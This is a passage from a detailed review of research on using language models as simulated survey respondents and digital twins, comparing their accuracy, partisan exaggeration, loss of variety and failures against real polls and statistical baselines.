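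1 − Σ |F_model(i) − F_survey(i)| / (k − 1)

They averaged this over all the questions. A score of 1 means identical answers, and moving an answer by one option costs less than moving it by three. A made-up question with four options shows how to read the score:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model that mostly says "agree" | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.77 |
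| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.93 |

The first model scores 0.77 even though half its answers would have to change to match the survey, and the second scores 0.93 even though it has no information about the public. The scores of 0.69 to 0.80 that Santurkar and colleagues report for OpenAI's models are therefore less impressive than they look.

Older adults, widowed people and Mormons were among the worst matched of the 60 demographic groups studied. The first two groups may well write less online than other people, so this result at least fits the theory that the training text is skewed. The mismatch persisted when the researchers prompted models to answer as members of a particular group.

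Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to adopt personas with demographic and political traits and rate how warmly each felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), but they varied less from persona to persona than real respondents' ratings did.

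*AI-generated survey data* also uses regression to estimate how each trait relates to people's feelings when the other traits stay the same, such as how much warmer women feel towards a group than men of the same age and party do. Of these estimates, 48 percent were wrong, and 32 percent of the wrong ones had the opposite sign. About 15 percent of all the estimates therefore had the wrong sign, even though the averages in the data were nearly correct.

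Bisbee and colleagues' results also changed with the wording of the prompt and when the team repeated the exercise three months later. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) observe in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later papers have generally cited the study as evidence of how well language models reproduce topline survey results.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether digital twins made from profile information could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

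The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Both errors would occur if every twin gave the most common answer for its kind of person, much as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues repeated persona prompts.

Pew Research Center interviews people for its own polls and believes this is essential, so it isn't a neutral judge of AI estimates. But its findings agree with work by others. In a May 2026 Q&A, it had already concluded from earlier studies that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, reflect Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

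### Thirty policy questions

Shor and colleagues give the most detailed account of how these errors are related. Their paper is a draft with several sections still empty, but its tables cover about 30 models. They gave each model the profiles of people who had answered the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans, and asked for each person's position on 30 policies, on subjects including abortion, guns, health care, immigration and trade. They chose 2021 because they could be reasonably sure that every model's training data extended that far.

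Average topline error ranged from 8 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 points for Tulu 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still off by 30 points on its worst question, and GPT-5 mini was off by 61 points on its worst. The table shows the median error over the 30 policies, in percentage points, for the whole sample and for each party.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
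|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 11.8 | 21.2 | 23.9 |

Every model in the study had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats, usually about twice as large. Most models also had much smaller errors for the whole sample than for the parties, because mistakes about one party cancelled mistakes about the other. GPT-3.5's average error was 10 points for the whole sample but about 21 points when weighted across the three party groups.

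In the clearest case, Gemini 3 Flash had one of the best toplines but some of the worst party estimates. A researcher who chose it over GPT-4.1 nano for its topline would get less accurate estimates for every party group except Independents.

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, had a smaller average topline error than GPT-5 mini. But most of the models were small or cheap versions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

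To find the direction of the errors, Shor and colleagues combined each real or simulated person's 30 answers into a single position from left to right. In 26 of the 27 models they analysed this way, the simulated gap between the parties was wider than the real one. The gap was nearly twice as wide in GPT-5 mini and more than three and a half times as wide in Claude 3 Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast. Simulated Republicans were almost always too conservative and simulated Democrats almost always too liberal.

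The models relied heavily on the party named in the profile and used the person's other traits much less accurately. A model that assigns Republican positions to anyone whose profile includes "Republican" will usually match the party's majority position on an issue but overstate how many Republicans hold it.

### Black Republicans and other small groups

People often suggest using silicon samples for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues conclude that these samples perform substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, but their figures, which cover only GPT-3.5, are more mixed.

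| Group | People in the survey | Average error (points) | Policies with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 24 of 30 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 27 of 30 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 21 of 30 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 24 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 25 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 27 of 30 |
| Black Independents | 514 | 18.9 | 25 of 30 |
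| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-3.5's average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans than for Republicans in general. The error depended far more on a group's party than on how rare the group was. But the model correctly predicted the majority position of Black Republicans on only half the policies, no better than chance. It seems to have simulated them as ordinary Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of those majorities may be due to sampling error, especially where opinion was almost evenly split.

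These figures also suggest why Pew's twins might do badly for Black adults. White respondents include many members of both parties, so if a model makes Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative, the errors largely cancel in the total for White respondents. They would cancel much less for Black respondents, of whom 73 percent in this survey were Democrats and 5 percent were Republicans. A model could therefore do worse for Black adults as a group even if it were no less accurate for individual Black adults. It may also be less accurate for individuals, since GPT-3.5's average error was about 4 points higher for Black Democrats than for White Democrats.

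### Rearranging the facts

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of facts in a profile matters. For each of 200 respondents, they gave GPT-3.5 the same demographic and ideological facts in 100 random orders, without changing the wording.

Simulated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Simulated support for increasing border patrols varied less, from 32 to 38 percent. The highest and lowest results differed by at least 10 percentage points on 13 of the 30 policies.

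These are extremes from 100 attempts, so they exaggerate the problem for someone who runs a survey once. The standard deviation was typically about 2 points, so most orders gave results within about 4 points of the average. Some of this variation may come from the random choice of tokens rather than the order. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, but pollsters can shrink it by interviewing more people. Adding profiles in the same order doesn't reduce an error caused by the order.

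The best models matched an individual's real answer 72 percent of the time. Shor and colleagues compare this with always predicting the majority opinion, which their scores imply was right about 57 percent of the time. That seems too low for a set of policies that includes some as popular as background checks on gun buyers, so they probably guessed the same answer for all 30 policies. Guessing each policy's own majority answer would be right more often, so the models' advantage would be smaller.

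Keeping only the answers that a model labels as high-confidence sometimes helps. GPT-4.1 nano labelled 43 percent of its answers high-confidence, and 81 percent of those were right. GPT-5 mini labelled 89 percent that way, but only 72 percent of those were right.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight has run several tests of silicon samples and generally advises against replacing people with them. The company sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but its conclusions are broadly similar to those of Shor and colleagues, and its tests cover a wider range of questions.

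Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared 1,500 real respondents with simulated versions of them from five OpenAI models. Average topline error ranged from 4 to 23 points across models, and errors for demographic subgroups averaged 8 points. GPT-4o-mini did best. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 after the paper's first draft, and both did worse than GPT-4o-mini in Verasight's tests. Errors were larger on questions unlikely to appear in the training text.

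For *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), Verasight then used GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting history and an attitude to the profile. These changes didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 points.

In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 US adults and a matching silicon sample. This made it harder for the company to pick questions the method would do badly on, although many of the contributors presumably also make a living from surveys. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports that the silicon sample failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political subjects.

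Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest version of the method they could. It came within about 2 points of the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and for the vote for Congress, but its error was as high as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

One explanation for this gap is that models learn from published polls, which cover Trump's approval far more often than zoning rules. If so, the models do well on questions that a customer could answer by looking up a recent poll.

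The other explanation is party affiliation. Suppose a sample is 45 percent Republican, 45 percent Democratic and 10 percent independent, and that 88 percent of Republicans, 6 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of independents approve of Trump. Overall approval is then 0.45 × 88 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.10 × 35, or about 46 percent. Anyone who has the party labels and roughly knows the three approval rates could estimate this total. It is much harder to guess how Republicans and Democrats divide on zoning.

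The question about Trump's approval is both familiar and partisan, so Verasight's results can't show whether familiarity or partisanship matters more. A better test would include new questions that split the parties sharply and familiar ones that don't.

### Other countries

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model on questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they prompted it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards those of people there, but sometimes reflected cultural stereotypes. Translating the questions into a country's language did not necessarily bring the model's answers closer to those of people in that country.

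*Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, compares three newer models (GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4) with 600 people in the United States and Egypt. For each country, the student gave each model persona prompts at three levels of detail, which produced 18 simulated datasets. The models got the overall pattern of approval right but matched individual questions less consistently and individual people poorly. They did considerably worse for Egypt. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of detail in the prompt, which made little difference.

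The weaker results for Egypt fit the theory about training text, because English-language web text contains relatively little by Egyptians. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared matched pairs of Egyptians and Americans and found a similar gap in a model trained mostly on English. Neither comparison can show whether the gap comes from a shortage of Egyptian authors or from weaker skills in Arabic.

Results outside the United States are sometimes good. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) describes a 2025 test against a Chilean survey in which simulated answers were excellent on some questions about trust, though accuracy varied widely across questions and demographic groups.

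A good match doesn't prove that the persona helped, since the model might have given the same answer without one. When Taday Morocho and colleagues simulated American respondents to the World Values Survey, leaving out the respondents' traits barely changed accuracy on most questions. Shor and colleagues did find party effects, but they used different models and asked about policies on which parties often take sides. Traits may matter less for questions about everyday values.

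### Does accuracy for a group show who wrote the corpus?

A model can do worse for one group than another without having learned less about it, so these results don't necessarily show who is missing from the training text. For example, models do worse for Republicans, but that may not be because they learned from too few Republicans.

Suppose 90 percent of one group gives the same answer to a question and the other group splits 60 to 40. The table shows the error for two models that have learned nothing about the size of either majority.

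| Group | Real split | Error if the model answers at random | Error if everyone gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 90–10 | 40 points | 10 points |
| Divided | 60–40 | 10 points | 40 points |

A model that answers at random seems to best represent a group whose members disagree with each other, while a model that always gives the majority answer seems to best represent a group whose members mostly agree. Neither result is evidence about who wrote the training text.

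In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models gave near-random answers, which is an example of the first problem. This result casts some doubt on earlier findings about which groups models represent. For example, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base models were closest to moderates, but random answers could have produced that result if moderates are more evenly divided than liberals and conservatives are.

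The errors in the newer tests look more like the second problem, in which every simulated person gives the majority answer. GPT-3.5's average error for Republicans was nearly 30 points, although it chose the correct majority on 24 of the 30 policies. Random answering can't be the main problem, because it would match 50 percent of individuals on a question with two options, and most of Shor and colleagues' models matched about 70 percent.

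The higher error for Republicans may only mean that they disagree among themselves more than Democrats do on these policies. If 88 percent of Democrats support a policy and 73 percent of Republicans oppose it, giving everyone their party's majority answer produces errors of 12 points for Democrats and 27 for Republicans, close to the typical errors in the study. The human answers are public, so researchers could check how divided each party was.

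### Which errors fit a skewed corpus

In 26 of Shor and colleagues' 27 models, simulated Republicans were too conservative. The simplest training-data explanation, that models lean left because the web does, is therefore probably not the main cause, since it predicts simulated Republicans who are too liberal. Ceron and colleagues did find about two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining text.

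Another form of the theory fits the results better. Törnberg's surveys show that people with strong feelings about the parties post more about politics. A model trained on their posts should portray Democrats as too liberal and Republicans as too conservative, which is what happened. Text that outsiders write about each party could have a similar effect.

The evidence from base models counts against both of these explanations. If the corpus caused the exaggeration, it should already be there after pretraining, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models made group differences too small and that post-training made them too large. Their comparison covered only three pairs of models and one survey about the economy, so it isn't decisive, but it makes post-training the more likely cause of the exaggerated gaps reported by Pew and by Shor and colleagues.

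Independents are better evidence for a general slant to the left because their profiles don't name either party, so the model's default opinions should have more influence on their answers. In 22 of the 27 models, simulated Independents were to the left of real ones. But Ceron and colleagues found an even stronger left lean in post-training data, so this error could come from either stage.

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a general slant more directly in *Machine Bias* and found evidence against it, since the bias varied randomly by topic. They agree with critics that models can't replace survey respondents, but don't think a consistent social bias is the reason.

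These results are stronger evidence against a single over-represented group than against a skewed corpus, because the mix of authors may change with the topic. Since a changing mix could be used to explain any result, researchers would have to predict the models' errors from the training text before looking at the survey.

Ceron and colleagues found that in RefinedWeb, one of the corpora they examined, documents supporting stronger environmental protection far outnumber those opposing it, while documents about restricting migration are nearly evenly split. If the corpus shapes the simulated public, a base model trained on RefinedWeb should overstate support for environmental rules more than it misjudges support for immigration limits. This prediction could be tested against the 2021 survey, which asked about both subjects.

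Some errors can't come directly from the training text. Rearranging a profile doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining, yet it moved some of GPT-3.5's estimates by 10 points or more. Porter reports that Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompts three months apart, after an update to the underlying model. OpenAI could have changed the training text, the post-training or both, and people outside the company can't tell which.

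## Whether simulated respondents resemble real people

A silicon sample can match a survey's percentages on every question and still contain many simulated people unlike any real respondent. Comparing percentages can't reveal this, because each percentage covers one question and doesn't show how the same person answered the others. Researchers have therefore examined the biographies that models write for simulated people, the combinations of opinions those people hold, and whether digital twins answer like the individuals they represent.

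### People the model makes up

A census records age, sex, race and state, but not whether someone goes to church or worries about money. Developers who want fuller personas often have a language model write the missing details. These details are latent attributes too, but because the model writes them out, researchers can see what difference they make.

Li and colleagues started with their census-based profiles and made personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail:

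- the demographic facts alone
- those facts plus objective details, such as occupation and income
- all of that plus attitudes and values
- a free-form biography

They then had models vote in US presidential elections and answer opinion questions as these people. The more detail the model had written, the further left the simulated public moved. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote full biographies, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Answers to the opinion questions also shifted.

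Adding details to simulated biographies shouldn't change the overall vote share if the model gets the proportions of those details right. Suppose 40 percent of the men who fit a profile attend church, and 80 percent of the churchgoers and 40 percent of the others vote Republican. The Republican share is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40, or 56 percent. A model might get both voting rates right but write biographies in which only 10 percent of the men attend church. Its Republican share would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40, or 44 percent, which turns a Republican majority into a minority.

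The drift suggests that the people a model describes differ from those it simulates when given only a bare profile, but it doesn't show that the training text causes the difference. Post-training is a plausible cause, since a model trained to be an agreeable assistant may write about agreeable people. A long biography may also make the model more likely to give the most common answer for each type of person.

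Longer descriptions don't necessarily make a simulated population more varied. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer personas reduced the diversity of models' behaviour.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) points out that a model can score well at following personas by exaggerating them. If some personas are meant to be high in a trait and others low, pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale keeps them in the right order. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between the groups was 13.7 standard deviations, so they hardly overlapped. A version trained further on personas had a smaller gap of 9.6 standard deviations but covered less of the human range.

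### Combinations of answers

The table shows invented results for a survey that asks 100 real people and two silicon samples whether they attend church weekly and whether they support legal abortion.

| Attends church | Supports legal abortion | Real people | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| No | No | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 35 | 50 | 25 |

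Every column has 50 churchgoers and 50 supporters of legal abortion, so both silicon samples match the real totals exactly. But 30 of the real people gave answers that go against the usual pattern. Sample A has nobody like them, and sample B has too many because its answers to the two questions are unrelated.

With 100 questions, almost no two people give identical answers throughout, so researchers need a measure of how close the nearest match is. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose the respondent coverage gap. They find the simulated respondent whose answers are closest to each real respondent's, and record the distance between the two, averaged over the questions. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-matched 5 percent of real people exceed, and divide it by the same figure for real people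 matched with each other:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → other real)

A value of 1 means the simulated people match as well as another sample of real people would. Higher values mean that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

One study tested six models on 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. For each of several hundred groups defined by a combination of traits, such as women in their thirties, it simulated 100 respondents and compared them with real people in the same group. When a model answered a question, its prompt included up to three of that simulated person's earlier answers.

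The comparison also included three statistical methods that use no language model. The simplest uses the real percentages to draw each answer independently, as in sample B. Another sorts respondents into two types, each with its own percentages. The third, a Gaussian copula, reproduces the percentages and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. The "corrected" columns show the results after the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question.

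| Source of respondents | WVS | WVS, corrected | ANES | ANES, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | | 1.000 | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | | 1.091 | |
| Two types of respondent | 1.105 | | 1.143 | |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.158 | | 1.250 | |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
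| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately. This comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same real people they used for scoring. The corrected columns are fairer because they give the models the right percentages too. In those columns, every model does better than separate draws, so the models must have learned something about which opinions go together. But they still do worse than the copula, which uses only the relationships between pairs of questions.

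Llama-3.3-70B, gemma-4-12B and gemini-3.1-flash-lite produced respondents close to some real people but left others out, much like sample A. On the ANES, the other three models also produced respondents unlike anyone in the real sample.

Generating more simulated people improved scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the WVS, while separate draws from the real percentages reached 1.003. This may be partly because large silicon samples often contain few distinct personas. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), each persona had four stated traits, so 500 simulated respondents came from only 57 to 120 different prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical.

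Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt lowered the gap for every model on both surveys, though never below the copula's. Larger models, including gpt-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't beat the copula either. The study covers only Americans. It also uses only fairly standard prompts, so other prompts might do better.

Checking correlations between questions doesn't always reveal the problem. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that one existing correlation score doesn't change if a researcher shuffles the answers to each question among people with the same demographic traits. A respondent's answer on abortion may then come from one person and the answer on religion from another, but the score is still perfect.

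### Opinions tied too closely together

Church attendance and opposition to abortion go together too reliably in sample A, where their correlation is 1, compared with 0.4 among the real people. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) looked for this pattern in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans.

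The study measured constraint, which is how far people's opinions on some subjects predict their opinions on others. One of its measures is the share of variation in answers that a single scale, such as left to right, can explain. Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated people than among real ones. The models also missed weaker patterns that don't fit the main scale. For example, some people might want higher taxes on the rich but less immigration.

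In 2026, Park, Zou and colleagues revised their 2024 study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using Claude Opus 5.5 and found the same problem. They compared 1,052 Americans with simulations of each person. One set of simulations used only demographic facts, including political orientation, and another used a long interview and survey answers.

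| Measure | Real people | Demographic facts | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Variation that one scale explains | 14% | 43% | 24% |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

A model that gives every persona its group's majority answer would make answers to different questions too strongly correlated, even if it had learned the right percentages for each group. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second say yes to each of two questions. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, their correlation across the whole population is 0.16. If every persona gives its group's majority answer, the correlation rises to 1.

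Barrie and Cerina's results fit this explanation. When they took the persona's stated traits into account, constraint fell far more for the models than for real people, so the traits explained much more of the models' consistency. As with the exaggerated gaps between parties, the cause could be post-training, the training text or both.

### Twins of real people

A simulation can match the population's combinations of opinions and still be wrong about particular people. If we swapped all the answers of two digital twins (simulated copies of real people), the population's opinions would stay the same, but each twin would have the wrong person's answers. Pew's digital twins did poorly at estimating public opinion, and other researchers have checked twins against the people they copy.

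The largest of these tests, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used participants from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had answered more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as sharing misinformation, hiring by algorithm and luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions.

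Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average difference between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy for that answer is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. Correlation, calculated separately for each question, shows whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
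|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using more than 500 answers instead of 14 facts barely changed accuracy, but it raised the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their simulated twins both answer 3, each is off by 1. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by 1, but they are now in the same order as the people.

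Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is low. Its square is about 0.04, so on a typical question the twins' answers account for roughly 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. Changing the temperature raised the correlation to at most 0.232, and switching to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve on that.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented people. The most basic is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, and 25.2% away from the real person's.

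The twins may also have relied on stereotypes. Their answers differed by only 0.132 of the scale from those of personas given only demographic facts, so giving a twin hundreds of the person's other answers often changed little. But people's answers contain some randomness that no twin can predict, so even a good twin might be closer to another model's answer than to that of the person it simulates.

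The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics. The results for education and income are consistent with such people writing more of the training text, but the ratings used in post-training could have the same effect. Accuracy may be higher for moderates simply because the twins' answers tend to cluster and the measure penalises large errors.

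The twins also had ideological biases that don't fit neatly on a left-right scale. Compared with their human counterparts, they trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found online targeting less intrusive. These answers sound rather like a polite AI assistant's, although Peng and colleagues say the biases could come from the corpus, human feedback or the developer's standing instructions to the model.

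The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer perfectly on questions with correct answers and showed better quantitative judgement than the people they copied.

### Why a more favourable study disagrees

The first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park and colleagues, reported much more optimistic results. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life history and views on society. Simulations using the transcripts matched the participants' GSS answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

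That percentage needs a baseline. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues report how often several methods gave exactly the participant's answer on 150 GSS questions:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
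| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations scored 72.8, which is 92 percent of the participants' own consistency score of 79.5. But giving everyone the most common answer scored 59.3, or 75 percent of that consistency, without distinguishing between people. A better measure is how much of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5 each method closed. Demographic facts closed about 5 percent of it, the interview alone closed half, and the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds.

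The earlier version's correlations also looked high compared with those in the funhouse study. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's team had calculated them across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Because some opinions are more popular than others, a simulation that gives everyone the average answer to each question can score well across questions, even though its correlation across people would be zero.

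Scoring is only part of the explanation, however. Park and colleagues' simulations that used interview and survey answers matched the participant they were modeled on 73 percent of the time and a generic simulation 64 percent. The demographic simulations matched their participant 61 percent of the time and the generic simulation 75 percent. The richer simulations had therefore picked up something particular to each person.

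The remaining difference probably comes from how closely the questions relate to what the model has read about the person. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion, family and work, which the interviews had covered. They removed GSS questions that duplicated the interview or each other, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, many of which had little to do with the earlier questionnaire.

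Even with Park and colleagues' method, more information about participants didn't help much when it was less closely related to the task. In games where participants divided real money, simulations using the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.27 using demographic facts alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody.

Park and two other members of the team cofounded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

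### What the average answer can explain

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) puts the disagreement in a common framework by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. The paper compares simulations from four public datasets with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers to the same question.

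The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. In the dataset containing GPT-3's original predictions from Argyle and colleagues, the baseline scored 76.6 and GPT-3 scored 75.3. A customer who has no human answers can't use this baseline, but its success means that a high accuracy score is poor evidence that a simulation has captured anything about an individual.

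Some differences between people are just noise, since people change their answers. Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much. They found that the variation in people's deviations from the average consisted of:

- 38.8 percent noise, which changed between the two occasions
- 6.4 percent a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers in general
- 54.8 percent stable reactions to particular questions

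The language model accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those stable reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions accounted for 58 percent, so most of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

The model did far better on related subjects, recovering about a quarter of the stable reactions to ten questions on government policies but less than 1 percent of those to 29 other questions. This supports the view that Park and colleagues got better results partly because their interviews and surveys covered subjects similar to those in the test.

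### Whether more facts overcome the learned population

If a model is given enough true facts about a person, the mix of people in its training text could stop affecting its answer to a particular question. Fictional details that the model generates can't have this effect, because they come from the population it learned from that text. This is why real interviews improved Park and colleagues' simulations, while model-written biographies made Li and colleagues' worse.

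A study by Prolific suggests that real interviews help but aren't sufficient. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer subjects, then tried to reproduce the results with synthetic respondents (Research Live, *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*). Prolific sells researchers access to human participants, so it benefits if simulations do badly. It also supplied the participants for the 19 twin studies, according to a company case study by Bhatia (2025).

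Simulating each person from demographic facts tripled the error compared with asking the model for the overall percentages. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the result was still worse than asking for the percentages directly. Asking for a probability for each option, instead of one answer per persona, reduced the error by 35 to 48 percent. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people.

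Park and colleagues had the opposite commercial interest but found something similar. Using their interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts reduced the loss of variety by 57 percent and the error in average answers by about half. Both groups found an improvement of around half, which is more believable because their interests are opposed, though they used different questions and methods.

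The model may also make poor use of facts that are in the prompt. For the 19 twin studies, Ahn and colleagues found that the simulations accounted for 0.1 percent of the variation in people's deviations when given no personal facts, 2.2 percent when given demographics and 4.4 percent when given the full record. An ordinary regression using the same records reached 9.0 percent. The regression had an advantage because it also learned from other participants' answers to the new questions, but its result shows that the records contained useful information that the model missed.

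Training on human answers can make the simulated population look more realistic without making the twins more accurate. After such training, GPT-4.1's answers varied 93 percent as much as people's, up from 63 percent, but the model captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as before. Park and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The model matched 75.2 percent of GSS answers, compared with 62.2 percent when the same training used only demographic facts. It therefore needed details about each person as well as examples of how people answer.

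There may also be a limit to how well any fixed description can simulate a person. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that people behave differently in different situations, and prove under two stated assumptions that no set of fixed personas can reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that depends on circumstances. The conclusion depends on those assumptions, but the weak results on money games and unfamiliar questions are consistent with it.

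Collecting enough true facts is also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They suggest using such detailed records only when the same simulations will answer many questions, and only on subjects the records cover. They note that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth its cost for predicting how somebody exercises.

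## Simulated experiments and the changing people behind them

An experiment tests what would change the opinions or behavior that a survey records. For example, an online shop might want to know whether more visitors would click a banner offering free shipping or one offering members 20 percent off. It would usually run an A/B test, which shows each banner to a random half of the visitors. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in clicks must come from the banner or from chance.

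*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) uses a similar pair of banners to define a simulated A/B test. The researcher gives a model a persona, one of the banners and a question, such as whether this person would click. The estimated effect is the average simulated answer for one banner minus the average for the other.

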